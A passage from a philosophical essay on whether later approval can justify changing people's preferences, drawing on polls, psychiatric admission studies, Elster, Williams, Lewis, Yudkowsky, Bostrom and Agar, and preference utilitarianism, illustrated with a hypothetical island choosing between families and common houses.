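New York began charging most drivers $9 to enter lower Manhattan in January 2025. A month earlier, a Siena College (2024) poll found that voters across the state opposed the toll, 51 to 29 per cent. City voters opposed it, 56 to 32, according to Newsmax's *Poll: Support for NYC Congestion Pricing Rises* (2025). By March, city voters favoured keeping the toll, 42 to 35, while voters in the nearby suburbs favoured ending it, 48 to 30 (NY1, 2025).

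Part of this apparent reversal may come from a change in the question. In December the pollsters asked whether people supported the governor's plan to bring in the toll, and in March they asked whether it should remain or go. Someone who dislikes upheaval could answer "no" to the first question and "remain" to the second without changing their mind about tolls. Statewide opinion also did not keep improving. Voters wanted to scrap the toll by 41 to 39 per cent in May and 44 to 37 in June, according to Siena College (2025), although a plurality in the city still wanted to keep it.

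City residents had the most direct experience of the results. amNewYork's *Congestion pricing* reports that over the first year, 11 per cent fewer vehicles entered the zone and weekday car speeds rose by 4 per cent. This suggests experience contributed to residents' support, though they also drive less and so had less to lose. The toll was also still open to change, because the federal government spent much of the year trying to end it.

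Field studies like these can't change whether a policy is in force while holding its merits fixed. Hamrak and Simonovits (2026), in *Status quo bias drives public support for drug policy in the USA*, come closer by asking 5,053 Americans about real drugs and invented ones with matching properties. Support for keeping a typical legal drug legal was about 39 points higher than support for legalising its invented counterpart. Support for legalising a typical illegal drug was about 13 points lower than for its counterpart. When the researchers gave randomly chosen respondents information about harm, the gap for legal drugs narrowed by about 18 points. So some of the preference for existing arrangements comes from ignorance that information can correct, but a good deal of it remained after respondents received the information.

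### Looking back on a forced admission

In 1975 the psychiatrist Alan Stone proposed that doctors should commit people to hospital against their will only where the patients might later be grateful, an idea known as the *thank you theory*. This gratitude seems to come from better information, because the illness itself may stop a patient from seeing that she needs help.

Some patients do change their minds in this way. Gardner and colleagues, in *Patients' revisions of their beliefs about the need for hospitalization* (1999), interviewed patients at admission and again after discharge. Of the 64 who had said they did not need hospital, 33 later said they had needed it, while only 9 of the 198 who had said they needed it changed their minds the other way. Random changes of mind would not produce such a lopsided result. Yet patients who had felt coerced still felt so afterwards, and they did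 not seem grateful even when they now agreed that they had needed hospital. Their later agreement can therefore be evidence that the doctors were right about the need without justifying how the doctors treated them.

Approval rates vary in larger studies. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* (McLaughlin, Giacco and Priebe, 2016) analysed data on involuntary patients in ten European countries. Of the 1,353 interviewed after three months, 62.6 per cent approved of their admission. In England, *Patients' views and readmissions 1 year after involuntary hospitalisation* (Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues, 2009) found that, a year later, only 40 per cent of 396 patients thought their admission had been justified. These 396 were a quarter of the 1,570 eligible patients, and the researchers suspect the true figure was lower.

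Not all of this approval is new. In a Norwegian study, *Psychiatric patients' attitudes towards being hospitalized*, nearly a third of involuntary patients said soon after admission that they wanted to be in hospital. People like them may approve a year later without having changed their minds.

Patients' approval of their admission varied with how the hospital had treated them. Among patients whom staff had medicated by force, 57.7 per cent approved, against 64.6 per cent of the rest, and McLaughlin and colleagues still found the association after adjusting for symptoms and country. In the English study, patients who were more satisfied with their treatment in the first week were more likely to call the admission justified a year later. No patient can undo an admission, so if people simply came to terms with whatever they could not change, approval should not depend much on treatment. The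 findings are therefore some evidence that approval responds to the merits of the treatment, though patients with a more positive outlook might also give higher ratings both times.

Nyttingnes, Husum and colleagues (2026), in *Patient experiences of coercion in mental healthcare*, reviewed 291 interview-based and similar studies and found at least one negative experience in 279 of them. For involuntary admission, studies that asked patients afterwards reported positive experiences barely more often than studies that asked them during it. These figures count studies, so they don't show what share of patients felt either way, but widespread later gratitude should have produced a larger difference. Many patients never give the thanks that a doctor might predict and rely on.

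### Sour grapes

The philosopher Jon Elster made the best-known case for discounting adapted preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The title comes from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster was attacking the utilitarian idea that a good policy satisfies people's wants. The fox stopped wanting the grapes only because he couldn't reach them, yet that idea implies that he loses nothing by going without them.

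Elster calls a preference *adaptive* if it forms unconsciously, through a process that eases the frustration of wanting what one can't have. He distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might, and from changing one's mind through experience. He offers two ways to tell whether a preference is adaptive. If a person was free to take the other option, her preference for what she has can't be an adjustment to having no choice. And an adaptive preference should reverse when the missing option becomes available, while one learned from experience usually won't.

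Stockholm's referendum met the first condition. The prisoner is a simple case of the second, since we could open her door and see whether she heads for the sea. But if she has been inside for thirty years, she may be afraid to leave, and the test would then wrongly count her preference for the cell as something she had learned. The test is even harder to apply to people who grew up in the common houses, because they never gave up a wish for family life and so have no earlier preference to return to.

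The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) and *The Minority Body* (2016), objects to how people use the idea of adaptive preference. Many disabled people say that their disability does not make their lives worse and that they would not want a cure. Others often dismiss this as sour grapes. Barnes points out that the same explanation would fit people whose word we accept. A gay man in a hostile town might have an easier life if he were straight, he can't become straight, and he says he is glad to be gay. Few of us conclude that he is making the best of a misfortune. We treat the disabled person differently only because we have already decided that disability is bad, when her testimony was supposed to be evidence about whether it is.

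Barnes does not deny that some preferences are adaptive in a way that should worry us, but she argues that an adaptive history alone cannot show that a preference is one of them. A defender of Elster could answer that his tests don't mention disability, and that someone who turns down a real cure passes them. This answer seems right, but a defender who gives it concedes most of what Barnes wants, because many of the people whose testimony others dismiss would pass too. Passing would mean that their testimony deserves the same hearing as anyone else's, but it would not show that the testimony is correct.

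On the island, her objection applies to the earlier preferences as well as the later ones. The islanders can call the later approval of the common houses adaptive because the people who approve had no families to choose, but the islanders themselves had no common houses to choose when they learned to love family life. If a lack of alternatives discredits the 9 in the bottom row, it also casts doubt on the 6 and the −4 in the top row.

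### Acceptance that power has produced

Elster noted that the resignation of oppressed people can suit their rulers even when the rulers didn't cause it. Bernard Williams considered cases in which they did. In an essay published in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), he holds that people's acceptance of a justification for coercive power doesn't count if that same power produced the acceptance. He calls this the *critical theory principle*. It would disqualify the devotion of Rousseau's contented slaves, because their masters had formed it.

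Williams admits that it is hard to say what "produced" means here. Every government runs or licenses schools, and hardly anyone thinks that this alone cancels its citizens' consent. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002) he suggests asking whether people would give up the belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it. Suppose that servants think their masters are wiser than they are, and then discover that they think so only because the masters, who profit from the belief, have always told them so. If the discovery makes them give up the belief, their earlier acceptance of the masters' authority did nothing to justify it.

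The principle rules out one defence of an arrangement, but it doesn't show that the arrangement is wrong. If the nurses in the common houses have taught the children to approve of the houses, the designers can't cite that approval against someone who complains, but the houses might still be excellent. The same goes for parents, who have great power over small children and often teach them that children owe their parents love.

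Williams's question can also fail to rule out endorsements that should not count. A clever propagandist would teach the servants early on that everyone learns their beliefs from somebody and that masters naturally teach what is true. When the servants later discovered where their belief came from, they would see no reason to give it up. The question works only if people have some standards that those in power did not shape to protect themselves.

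### The earlier or the later judge

Policies designed to steer people's choices raise the same difficulty. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend small changes in how choices are presented, such as enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out. They say the aim is to make people better off "as judged by themselves", so that officials don't impose their own values. This standard is clear when someone already wants to save but keeps forgetting to fill in the form. But an employee may be glad of her pension if the firm enrols her and equally glad of her higher pay if it doesn't. In a 2018 article on the standard, Sunstein granted that a nudge can itself create the preferences people have afterwards, and that several options may then meet the standard without it determining which to choose.

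People can also change their minds more than once. Someone resolves in the afternoon not to go dancing, goes anyway, and regrets it in the morning. Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023), in *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*, quote Sunstein's question about why the planner or the regretful person should have authority over the one dancing, who may be having one of the best nights of her life. They consider rules that favour the present self, the earliest self or whichever preference she holds for most of her life, and find all of them arbitrary. The last rule would favour almost any lasting change. An islander who moved at thirty, came to approve of the move at thirty-five and died at eighty would have approved for forty-five years, but that doesn't show that she had become a better judge.

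Sunstein concludes that we need "some kind of external standard" about what makes the person's life better. This is reasonable for a pension scheme, because most people agree that poverty in old age is bad. It is harder for the islanders to use, because they and their successors disagree about that standard. Mitrouchev and Buonomo propose to settle first what makes someone the same person over time, but they find that philosophers don't agree about this. Even an agreed answer would help only with the adults who moved, because later generations in the houses would be different people and could be called the islanders' later selves only as a metaphor.

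### Education and indoctrination

Two nurses might both hope that the children will grow up to love the common houses. One explains the rules, answers questions and sends the older children to spend a summer with families on another island. The other makes them chant the founders' praises and punishes anyone who asks about parents. A good test should discount the approval that the second nurse produces, but not the approval that the first produces.

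Several natural tests fail. If we discount every value that someone else instilled without consent, we condemn both nurses, which was Howard's complaint against Rawls. Elster's requirement of a real alternative also fails for the early years, because a four-year-old in either house cannot choose another upbringing. Williams's question will often rule out the values the second nurse taught, but not if she has also taught the children a ready answer to it.

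A more promising test is whether the method that produced an endorsement would have worked equally well for a bad system. The second nurse's chanting fails this test because it would make children approve of any system, while the first nurse takes the risk that they will look around and disagree. But ordinary education also depends on methods that would work equally well for falsehoods. We don't use arguments to stop a two-year-old from biting, and children learn their multiplication tables by repetition, which could also teach them false ones. If we apply the test to each lesson, it rules out most of what children learn in early childhood.

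The test does much better when applied to the upbringing as a whole. We would ask whether the grown woman can find out how other people live, understand the best case for their way of life, say that she prefers it, and leave without being ruined. Early drill is then acceptable if later teaching equips her to question it. The second nurse fails, and most ordinary schools and families pass, though some only narrowly. The islanders can partly check this from outside by asking whether anyone leaves the houses and what happens to people who complain. If a tenth of each generation tried family life and most of them came back, the approval of those who stayed would be worth far more than unanimous praise from people who could not leave.

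Someone from a tradition that prizes obedience might object that this test favours open inquiry, which is one of the values in dispute. There is a good reply when approval is used as evidence. Approval is weak evidence if people could not have disapproved, whether or not anyone values inquiry for its own sake. The reply is weaker when approval is supposed to justify how the nurses treated a child, because that depends on what adults owe to children, which the two traditions disagree about.

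The test also applies to the present islanders. If their own parents never let them hear anything good about common houses, their −4 is weak evidence too. Both upbringings could well pass the test. Adults from each world could know the other well, be free to join it, and still prefer their own.

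## Whether what is valuable depends on who is valuing

Suppose both upbringings pass the test. The present islanders know the common houses well and still rate them at −4, while adults who grew up in the houses know family life well and still rate the houses at 9. Neither group has made a factual mistake that the other could correct. If we ask which group is right, we assume that the question has a correct answer, and philosophers disagree about whether it does.

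The phrase "the value the new world would have" is ambiguous for the same reason. It could mean how good the new world would be by a standard that applies whether or not anyone creates that world, or how good it would be by whatever standard people would hold once they lived there. An islander who says "the houses would be good if we built them" might mean either.

### Four readings

The table shows how four metaethical theories would judge the common houses, first if the islanders keep their families and then if they switch.

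| Theory | If they keep families | If they switch |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Good or bad, whatever anyone thinks | The same |
| Subjectivism fixed to present attitudes | Bad | Bad |
| Subjectivism that follows each world's attitudes | Bad | Good |
| Relativism | Bad by present values, good by later values | The same |

*Realists* hold that some things are valuable regardless of people's attitudes. If they are right, the −4 and the 9 are both opinions, and either could be mistaken. Later endorsement can then reveal that the houses are good, but isn't what makes them good.

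A fixed standard still allows the amount of value to change. Most realists count happiness as good, and people who loved the houses would probably be happier in them than people who hated them. A change in attitudes could therefore make the new world better. The reason to create it would then be the happy lives in it, and people's approval would matter only because it helped make them happy. A realist who thinks parental devotion is also good in itself would count its disappearance as a loss, even after everyone who minded had died.

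*Subjectivists* hold that things are valuable because of people's attitudes towards them, so they have to say whose attitudes count. Some judge value by the speakers' actual attitudes. On this view, a present islander who calls the houses bad is judging them by the top row of the attitude table, which includes a figure for the new world. She can foresee the 9 without changing her verdict, because it reflects only what other people would think.

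Later values can't change the standard she judges by, but that standard can give them weight. For example, someone who dislikes his neighbour's music may still want the neighbour to have his records. If the islanders similarly care whether other people get lives those people value, the −4 should already reflect that concern. If they reached −4 by imagining only themselves in the houses, they should reassess that figure.

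Other subjectivists judge each world by the attitudes of the people who live in it. On this reading, creating a world can make it good, because the people living in the houses would value them. But slavery would also be good wherever everyone, including the slaves, had come to love it. Subjectivists can avoid some of these results by counting only the attitudes people would keep if they were fully informed, although some cruel arrangements might still have supporters. The reading also gives the islanders little help in choosing, because their present world will be good too if they stay. They would need a further principle for comparing worlds that are each good by their own, different values.

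*Relativists* think that "good" is incomplete until someone names a standard, just as "to the left" is incomplete until someone says of what. On this view, the new world is bad by present values and good by later ones, and people who hold either set of values could accept this without disagreeing. The islanders would still have to vote. An islander who voted by her own values would not be making a mistake, but relativism alone gives her no reason to vote that way.

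Both kinds of subjectivist and the relativist could fill in the attitude table with the same four numbers and disagree only about which one the word "good" refers to. So when one of them says that the houses would, or would not, "really" be good, the islanders learn how she uses the word but nothing new about the houses. Realists disagree with all three about more than words, because they believe there is a further fact that the table leaves out.

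### Lewis's theory and the word "we"

The philosopher David Lewis developed a careful version of subjectivism for a 1989 symposium. In *Dispositional theories of value*, Lewis (1999) defines a value as anything we would tend to value under ideal conditions. For Lewis, valuing a thing means wanting to want it, so a man who craves cigarettes but wishes he didn't does not value smoking. Conditions are ideal when someone imagines the thing as fully and vividly as possible.

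On this definition, the common houses could be a value for the present islanders even though the islanders reject them. One islander may recoil from the houses and wish that she didn't, perhaps because she thinks her devotion to her own children makes her neglect the island's orphans. Another may never have imagined an ordinary evening there in any detail. Lewis's theory ties value to our attitudes, but he holds that we can be mistaken about what is valuable.

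The definition also depends on who "we" are. If "we" means everyone who ever lives, and the islanders and their successors would still differ under ideal conditions, then neither families nor common houses are values, because not everyone would value either. If "we" means a smaller group, some things are values for the islanders and others are values for their successors, which is a form of relativism. Lewis called his position "subjectivism with bells and whistles", and Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, reads him in the second way, so that what a person correctly calls good depends on that person's attitudes.

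Any theory like this raises an awkward question: would cruelty have been good if we had been disposed to value it? A subjectivist can avoid saying yes by using "we" to mean us as we actually are. We can do the same in ordinary language. Suppose a baker who owns an oven beat a fisherman who owns a boat in the island's last mayoral election. If the fisherman had won, the mayor would have owned a boat, but the person who *is in fact* mayor would still have owned an oven. "The mayor" refers to whoever holds the office in the situation we are imagining, while "the person who is in fact mayor" always refers to the baker. Similarly, if "value" means what people with our actual dispositions would value, cruelty would have been bad even in a world where we loved it, because our actual dispositions are against it.

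Lewis says his theory does not quite imply that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, but that it comes "too close for comfort". Defining "value" by our actual dispositions makes this worry harder to express but doesn't remove it. We can still say that, with other dispositions, we would have imagined cruelty just as vividly, felt just as sure of our verdict and called cruelty a value by the same method.

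The people in the common houses could also fix the word "value" to their own actual attitudes. They could then say that their way of life is good and would have been good even if they had grown up hating it. A present islander can say the same about families. Both would be speaking truly without contradicting each other, because each means different people by "we". Fixing the word this way therefore gives the islanders no argument that their successors couldn't repeat. The word "actual" is also a problem, because the later attitudes will be actual if the islanders switch. Bykvist raises this difficulty for theories of well-being.

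In a paper from the same symposium, also titled *Dispositional Theories of Value*, Smith (1989) explained why fixing the standard feels unsatisfying. Someone who loves Leningrad does not think that a Berliner who prefers Berlin is mistaken. Smith dislikes constant grinning, but he would readily get rid of this dislike if he had a method and a motive. But moral disapproval implies that the other person has gone wrong. If caring about justice were just another taste, those who care about it would have no more reason to keep their disapproval of the selfish than Smith has to keep his distaste for grinning.

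A subjectivist might answer that someone who cares about justice also dislikes the selfish person he could have been, so he has a reason to keep his attitude. Smith replies that the selfish person would equally dislike him for caring about justice. Each attitude looks peculiar beside the other, and extending either to all possible situations doesn't make it less arbitrary.

Smith proposes that morality consists of requirements of reason. One might be that if someone is in pain and you can relieve it, doing so is desirable, other things being equal. An act is right if you would want to do it after deliberating by valid principles like this. Every rational creature would reach the same result, so it wouldn't matter whose attitudes we started from. Lewis was unconvinced, and Smith quotes him as saying that "it won't help to juggle terms" by calling the connection rational. Smith admits that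 there may be no such principles. He thinks we would then have to either conclude that moral judgements are strictly false or settle for a relativistic theory.

The islanders and their successors presumably both accept a principle about pain, but they disagree about whether parents owe a special devotion to their own children. It is much harder to see which principle of reason either side of that disagreement has broken.

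Lewis has a bolder defence. He says that when we investigate values, we ignore the possibility that they differ from what we are disposed to value, and that his theory explains why, since it rules that possibility out. Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, answers that we don't always ignore it. Someone can care a great deal about having a spotless house and still doubt that a spotless house is of much value. An islander could have the same doubt about family love, however vividly she imagined it and however much she wanted to go on feeling it. Her doubt seems to make sense, which counts against Lewis's definition as an account of what people ordinarily mean. Svavarsdóttir thinks someone could still defend the definition as a proposal to change what we mean.

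She also asks what people want when they ask whether something is valuable. If they only want the correct answer, they should be grateful to an oracle who supplies it. But perhaps they want to do the thinking and feeling themselves, and then the oracle is as unwelcome as someone who names the killer when you have just started a thriller. She suggests that defenders of a theory like Lewis's should take the second view. On that view, even a perfect forecast that the islanders would value the houses after full reflection could not replace the reflection. A forecast of what the islanders' successors will think is even further from what the islanders need.

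### A pill that changes what we want

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, is much more comfortable with a fixed standard. In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), he says that the word "right" stands for an enormous set of questions people actually use to judge what happens, such as whether everyone survived, whether people are happy and whether they control their own lives. The word also covers the arguments that would change our minds if we heard them. We use this standard every day, though nobody could write it out in full.

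Yudkowsky explains the idea with the word "sexy". We can treat it as a function of two inputs, a person and the thing that person is looking at, so the answer varies with the person. Or we can fix one person's taste, which leaves a function of the thing alone. Yudkowsky treats "right" in the second way. He argues that if somebody slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people, killing would still not be right. He might kill, but something other than morality would be controlling his actions.

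This standard exists only in human minds, yet Yudkowsky thinks moral judgements can be plainly true. He imagines a mind that automatically sees every group of objects in terms of its remainder after division by five. Seventeen apples would look "2-ish" to such a mind. The remainder really is 2, even though it is not a physical part of the apples.

Suppose a pill makes the mind in this example divide by seven, so that seventeen apples now look "3-ish". The remainder after dividing by five is still 2, as Yudkowsky would say. But people who had always divided by seven would also be right to answer 3, and nothing about the apples favours one divisor over the other. Yudkowsky accepts something similar about morality, since he doesn't believe any argument could persuade every possible mind and hopes for agreement only among human beings. So he and Lewis would give much the same answer about the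 pill, and they differ mainly in how much it troubles them that other minds could fix a different standard in the same way.

Yudkowsky includes arguments people have not yet heard in the standard, so he can treat being persuaded differently from being drugged. If there are arguments that would persuade the islanders to accept the common houses, then the houses were already right by the islanders' own standard. If a drug in the water supply made them love the houses, that would not show that the houses met this standard. Living in the houses for twenty years is neither an argument nor a drug, and it is hard to say which it resembles more. Yudkowsky thinks the standard also includes what counts as an argument, so the islanders would have to use their present values to decide whether to trust how those years would change them.

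Yudkowsky's pill is a convincing example partly because everyone already agrees about killing. But suppose a slaveholder learns of a pill that would make him unable to bear owning another person. If he fixes "right" to his own standard, he can say what Yudkowsky says, that the pill would stop morality from controlling his actions. Yudkowsky could answer that the right arguments would have led the slaveholder to give up slavery, which may be true of many slaveholders. But if no argument would have moved this one, slavery is wrong only by our standard, and by his own he should refuse the pill.

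So the killing pill counts against the view that value follows whatever attitudes people come to have, but it doesn't show that present values deserve special authority. A realist would also say that killing would still be wrong after someone took the pill, and could add that the slaveholder ought to take his pill.

### Lives we cannot yet appreciate

Transhumanists favour using technology to overcome human limits, and they call beings far beyond those limits posthuman. Such beings might live for centuries and enjoy music too complex for any human to follow. In *Human vs. Posthuman* (Hughes, Bostrom and Moreno, 2007), a set of letters in the *Hastings Center Report*, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Nicholas Agar disagree about whether the value of such lives gives us a reason to become posthuman.

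Bostrom relies on Lewis's view, which he takes to be roughly that something is a value for you if you would want to want it when perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. On this view, some things could already be values for us even though we can't appreciate them, because we lack the capacities that full acquaintance would require. Bostrom thinks that becoming posthuman might be good for us much as growing up is good for an infant.

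Agar objected that we don't feel obliged to adopt dogs' values because they have a far better sense of smell than we do, and that posthumans' superior minds give us no more reason to adopt theirs. Bostrom concedes most of this. He accepts that posthumans might be mistaken about value, and that a very intelligent one might still be morally corrupt. Even a realist would therefore need further premises before deferring to them, and a subjectivist has less reason to defer, since posthumans' values might differ from ours. Bostrom claims only that our own values, if we examine them carefully, include some that we could not fully realise without becoming posthuman.

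Bostrom's main example is health. Most of us want to avoid cancer and dementia, and we don't stop wanting this at seventy. He estimates that people would live about a thousand years on average if lethal diseases disappeared and other causes of death stayed the same. People can see the appeal of this without acquiring new values.

Agar replies that Bostrom has misread Lewis, who was trying to describe the values we have now, not those we might acquire after a lobotomy, decades of heroin addiction or radical enhancement. Lewis warned against imagining a thing in a way that changes what we value. Agar's example is a drunk who says she wants to drive home. If she imagined the drive fully, she would see the danger and no longer want to drive. She has to imagine driving with human reflexes, and it is irrelevant that a perfectly rational being might drive faultlessly when drunk. Agar thinks a posthuman's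 taste in music is just as irrelevant to the value music has for us.

Agar seems right about the music. If we could become acquainted with it only by acquiring a new sensibility, our enjoyment would depend on that sensibility, whereas Lewis's definition concerns the dispositions we already have. But this reply does not answer the example of health, which depends on a wish we already have. Agar answers that example by arguing that a very long life may become less attractive when we imagine it in full. People who never grew old might have to give up having children to avoid overcrowding, and he says that "it doesn't seem mad to prefer kids". Here Agar and Bostrom both appeal to present human values and disagree only about what those values support.

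The islanders could sort their informants' claims in the same way. They already care about protection from a cruel father, so it gives them a reason to switch now. But the love of forty brothers and sisters may be valued only by people with different attitudes. If so, it gives the islanders no reason to switch, on a subjectivism fixed to present attitudes.

Agar says that Bostrom would need a theory on which posthuman experiences are objectively better than human ones to recommend those that humans can't value. Vaccari (2019) similarly holds in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?* that the only morally compelling answer to that question would be that posthumanity is a better state than present humanity, and rejects Bostrom's case for it. The transhumanist James Hughes grants part of the point in his own letter, saying that transhumanists must spell out what a good life is to be sure that they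 are "enhancing and not simply changing" people.

Agar's later work gives present attitudes a more general priority. In his book *Truly Human Enhancement*, he accepts some moderate enhancements but rejects radical ones, on grounds of both morality and self-interest. He objects to what he calls transformative change. McBain (2014), reviewing the book, describes this as a change in someone's mind or body that causes *and justifies* a significant shift in how she evaluates much of her life. Paul's transformative experiences are a problem because we can't know beforehand what they are like, but Agar's worry would remain even if we knew exactly what we would feel afterwards and that the feeling would be reasonable.

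Agar (2018), in *Transformative change in Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, illustrates this with films in which aliens that grow in pods take over people's minds and bodies. He argues that we shouldn't welcome the takeover even if we are convinced that we would have very positive experiences as pod aliens. When we decide, it is appropriate to prioritize our attitudes before the change over those we expect to have after it. *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* gives the example of Jane Austen's novels, which we care about because of what we learn from them about human beings. A posthuman might not miss them, but that wouldn't make their loss any smaller for someone deciding now.

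The pod example supports Agar's conclusion more strongly than it should, because many viewers will think the aliens kill their victims and replace them. Nobody is killed when an adult islander moves to the common houses and slowly comes to approve of life there. Bostrom's comparison with infants also shows that the priority can't be absolute. A six-year-old may find everything about adult life dull or disgusting, but few of us would let her stay six for ever for that reason. However, the comparison helps Bostrom only if the change makes us better judges, as growing up usually does, and the islanders and their successors each think the other side judges like a child.

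Even if the islanders agreed that the new world would contain more value, they might have good reason not to create it. Nolan notes that Lewis thought consequentialism, the view that right action depends on producing the best outcomes, "all wrong as everyday ethics". Lewis objected that a morality of equal concern for everyone betrays our particular affections, and he seems to have thought it wrong to steal from people nearby even if the money would do more good for distant strangers. An islander who agreed with him could accept that the common houses would be better on the whole and still refuse to hand over her daughter.

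## Whether creating satisfied desires adds value

People who grew up in the common houses would want to live there, and they would get what they wanted. If it is good in itself for people to get what they want, building the houses would create something good, even though the present islanders hate the idea. Whether this argument works depends on what is good about people getting what they want.

*Value Based on Preferences* (Rabinowicz and Österberg 1996) distinguishes two interpretations of preference utilitarianism, the theory that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. Suppose people want a rainforest to survive for its own sake. On the *satisfaction view*, the good thing is the combination of people wanting the forest to survive and the forest surviving. On the *object view*, the good thing is the forest's survival alone. It is good because people want it, but their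 wanting it is not part of what is good.

As long as people care about the forest, both views support saving it. The views diverge if a pill could make everyone just as fond of car parks. On the satisfaction view, we could hand out the pill, replace the forest with a car park and lose nothing, since people would still have what they wanted. On the object view, we would have destroyed something good, judged by the preferences people actually have, even though nobody would miss it.

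### The spectator and the participant

Österberg defends the satisfaction view and Rabinowicz the object view, and they connect each view with a different picture of moral thinking. In *Värde grundat på preferens*, Rabinowicz (1996) describes both pictures in a short Swedish version of the discussion. A *spectator* steps back from his own concerns and wishes everyone well. He can wish you well without wanting what you want, so he may see no point in stamps and still be pleased that you found the one you were after. A *participant* takes on other people's preferences as his own. If you want the forest to survive, he comes to want that too, and what then matters to him is the forest.

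In the first version of the attitude table, the present islanders favour families at 6 and the houses at −4, while their possible successors would favour the houses at 9. If these figures measure the satisfaction each world would contain, a spectator should want the islanders to switch, since 9 is more than 6. The −4 would matter to him only while people who felt that way were still alive. A participant who adopts the present islanders' preferences has no such reason to want the switch, because he compares 6 with −4.

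Rabinowicz thinks a participant should adopt only the preferences of actual people. For any way of life, some possible people would love it and others would hate it, and if we had to adopt all their preferences, these might cancel out. He also points out that we don't grieve over the suffering in merely possible worlds, and asks why we should care about what is not the case. This is less convincing when the choice determines who is actual, as it does on the island.

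Rabinowicz also argues that the satisfaction view fits badly with what motivates people. A woman who wants to understand relativity out of pure curiosity cares about understanding it, and need not care about having one more satisfied wish. He adds a point from the eighteenth-century philosopher Joseph Butler that if people wanted only to have their wants satisfied, they would have no wants to satisfy. So on the satisfaction view, value depends on people continuing to care about things like forests and physics, even though these things are not good in themselves. He also finds it hard to see why getting what we want would be good if everything we want is worthless. This last argument seems weaker, because it can matter that a child at a party finds the hidden key even if the key opens nothing.

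McNaughton and Garrard (1996) doubt that a spectator would arrive at the satisfaction view. A spectator so detached that he no longer cares about forests, stamps or families has no obvious reason to care whether people get them. They trace the view instead to the belief that only welfare matters and that people fare well when they get what they want. On this account, the object view is not a form of utilitarianism. If people today preferred a world with no conscious beings, the object view would imply that such a world was good, even though nobody would be there to benefit.

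According to van Roojen (1996), the object view can also recommend choices that no utilitarian would make. If everyone in some imagined world has always loved common houses, but actual people want even that world to consist of families, the object view implies that its inhabitants should have a life they would hate. Rabinowicz could reply that most of us want other people to have what suits them, but on his view the verdict would change if we did not want this.

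One remedy, which van Roojen suggests, is to keep the object view without tying it to actual preferences. Perhaps a thing is good for someone because she wants it, so a benevolent person would want people in any possible world to have whatever they would want there. On this version, the common houses would be good for those who grew up in them, much as they would be on the satisfaction view. So the object view supports the islanders' rejection only if it counts just their preferences.

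Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, reaches a similar result about individual well-being. Evangeline wants to meet the actor William Shatner, and she does. She can be equally well off on both views, which differ only on whether the good thing was the meeting or the combination of her wish and the meeting. Van Weelden prefers the object view, because Evangeline cares about the meeting and may be indifferent to the combination. If the combination is good for her anyway, then satisfied desire benefits people whether or not they care about it, as some philosophers say knowledge does. He calls this *creeping objectivism*. He also notes that choosing between the views does not settle how to treat desires that someone doesn't have yet but will acquire.

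### Arneson's pill and "bare persons"

The philosopher Richard Arneson imagines that he is married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and dedicated to philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that would remove these desires and leave him wanting only "casual sex, listening to sectarian religious sermons, mindless work, and TV watching". The new desires are easy to satisfy, so he would have more satisfaction over his lifetime if he took the pill.

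If more satisfaction always makes a life better, Arneson should take the pill. If what matters is satisfying his current desires, he should refuse, because taking it would leave nearly all of them unsatisfied. To avoid relying on our low opinion of television and sermons, Michael St. Jules, in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, gives Arneson a respectable new passion, reading about science, for which he happily abandons Sam and everyone else. Taking the pill still seems like a bad choice in this version.

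In *Social unity and primary goods* (1982), Rawls had already objected that theories recommending such bargains treat people as *bare persons*, who are "ready to consider any new convictions and aims" and will drop old loyalties whenever this promises more satisfaction overall. A man who would give up his wife for a hobby whenever he expected this to bring more satisfaction does not seem to love her much. The islanders would be bare persons too if they gave up their children simply because they expected to be more satisfied with the replacement.

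Brian Barry replied in 1989 that Rawls had misread the idea that satisfaction is valuable. Barry took the idea to mean that it is good to satisfy the wants a person actually has, not to have as many satisfied wants as possible (Dietz 2023, *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*). On this view, we can favour satisfying existing desires and be neutral about creating new desires that will be satisfied. Arneson would then gain nothing from acquiring an easily satisfied love of sermons.

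Another response is that we can't compare Arneson's life before the pill with his life after it, because his standards would be too different. Arneson wrote that if a friend swallowed such a pill by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. But then, as St. Jules points out, we would seem to have no reason to prevent the accident. Yet most of us would knock the pill out of the friend's hand for his sake.

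Arneson would not want his old life back once he had taken the pill. But if a second pill restored his old attachments, he could look back and judge that taking the first had been a mistake, so his approval would depend on which pill he had taken last.

### Parfit's drug

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines offering to improve your life by making you addicted to a drug. After one injection, you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another. The desire becomes unpleasant only if it goes unsatisfied for an hour, and he will give you ample supplies of the drug for life. The injections give no pleasure, and the rest of your day goes on as before.

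You would not welcome this offer, and you would always regret becoming addicted. But the regret might be much weaker than the morning desire. Suppose each satisfied craving counts for 10 and each day's frustrated wish to be cured counts for −2. The drug then adds 8 points a day, or 80,000 over 10,000 days. If we measure how well a life goes by adding up satisfied desires and subtracting frustrated ones, Parfit has benefited you enormously.

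Parfit proposes counting only *global preferences*, which are preferences about one's life, or a large part of it, considered as a whole. You prefer a life without the addiction to a life with it, so the drug makes your life worse however many cravings you satisfy. This seems right, and it explains why the number of satisfied desires matters so little.

But suppose the drug has a second ingredient, which makes you prefer the addict's life as a whole. You now wake each morning glad to be someone who needs the drug, and you pity people who don't. Your life has become worse according to the global preference you held before the injection, but better according to the one you hold afterwards. Appealing to global preferences gives us no way to choose between the two. Nor does it help in the islanders' case, because every number in their attitude table already concerns a whole way of life.

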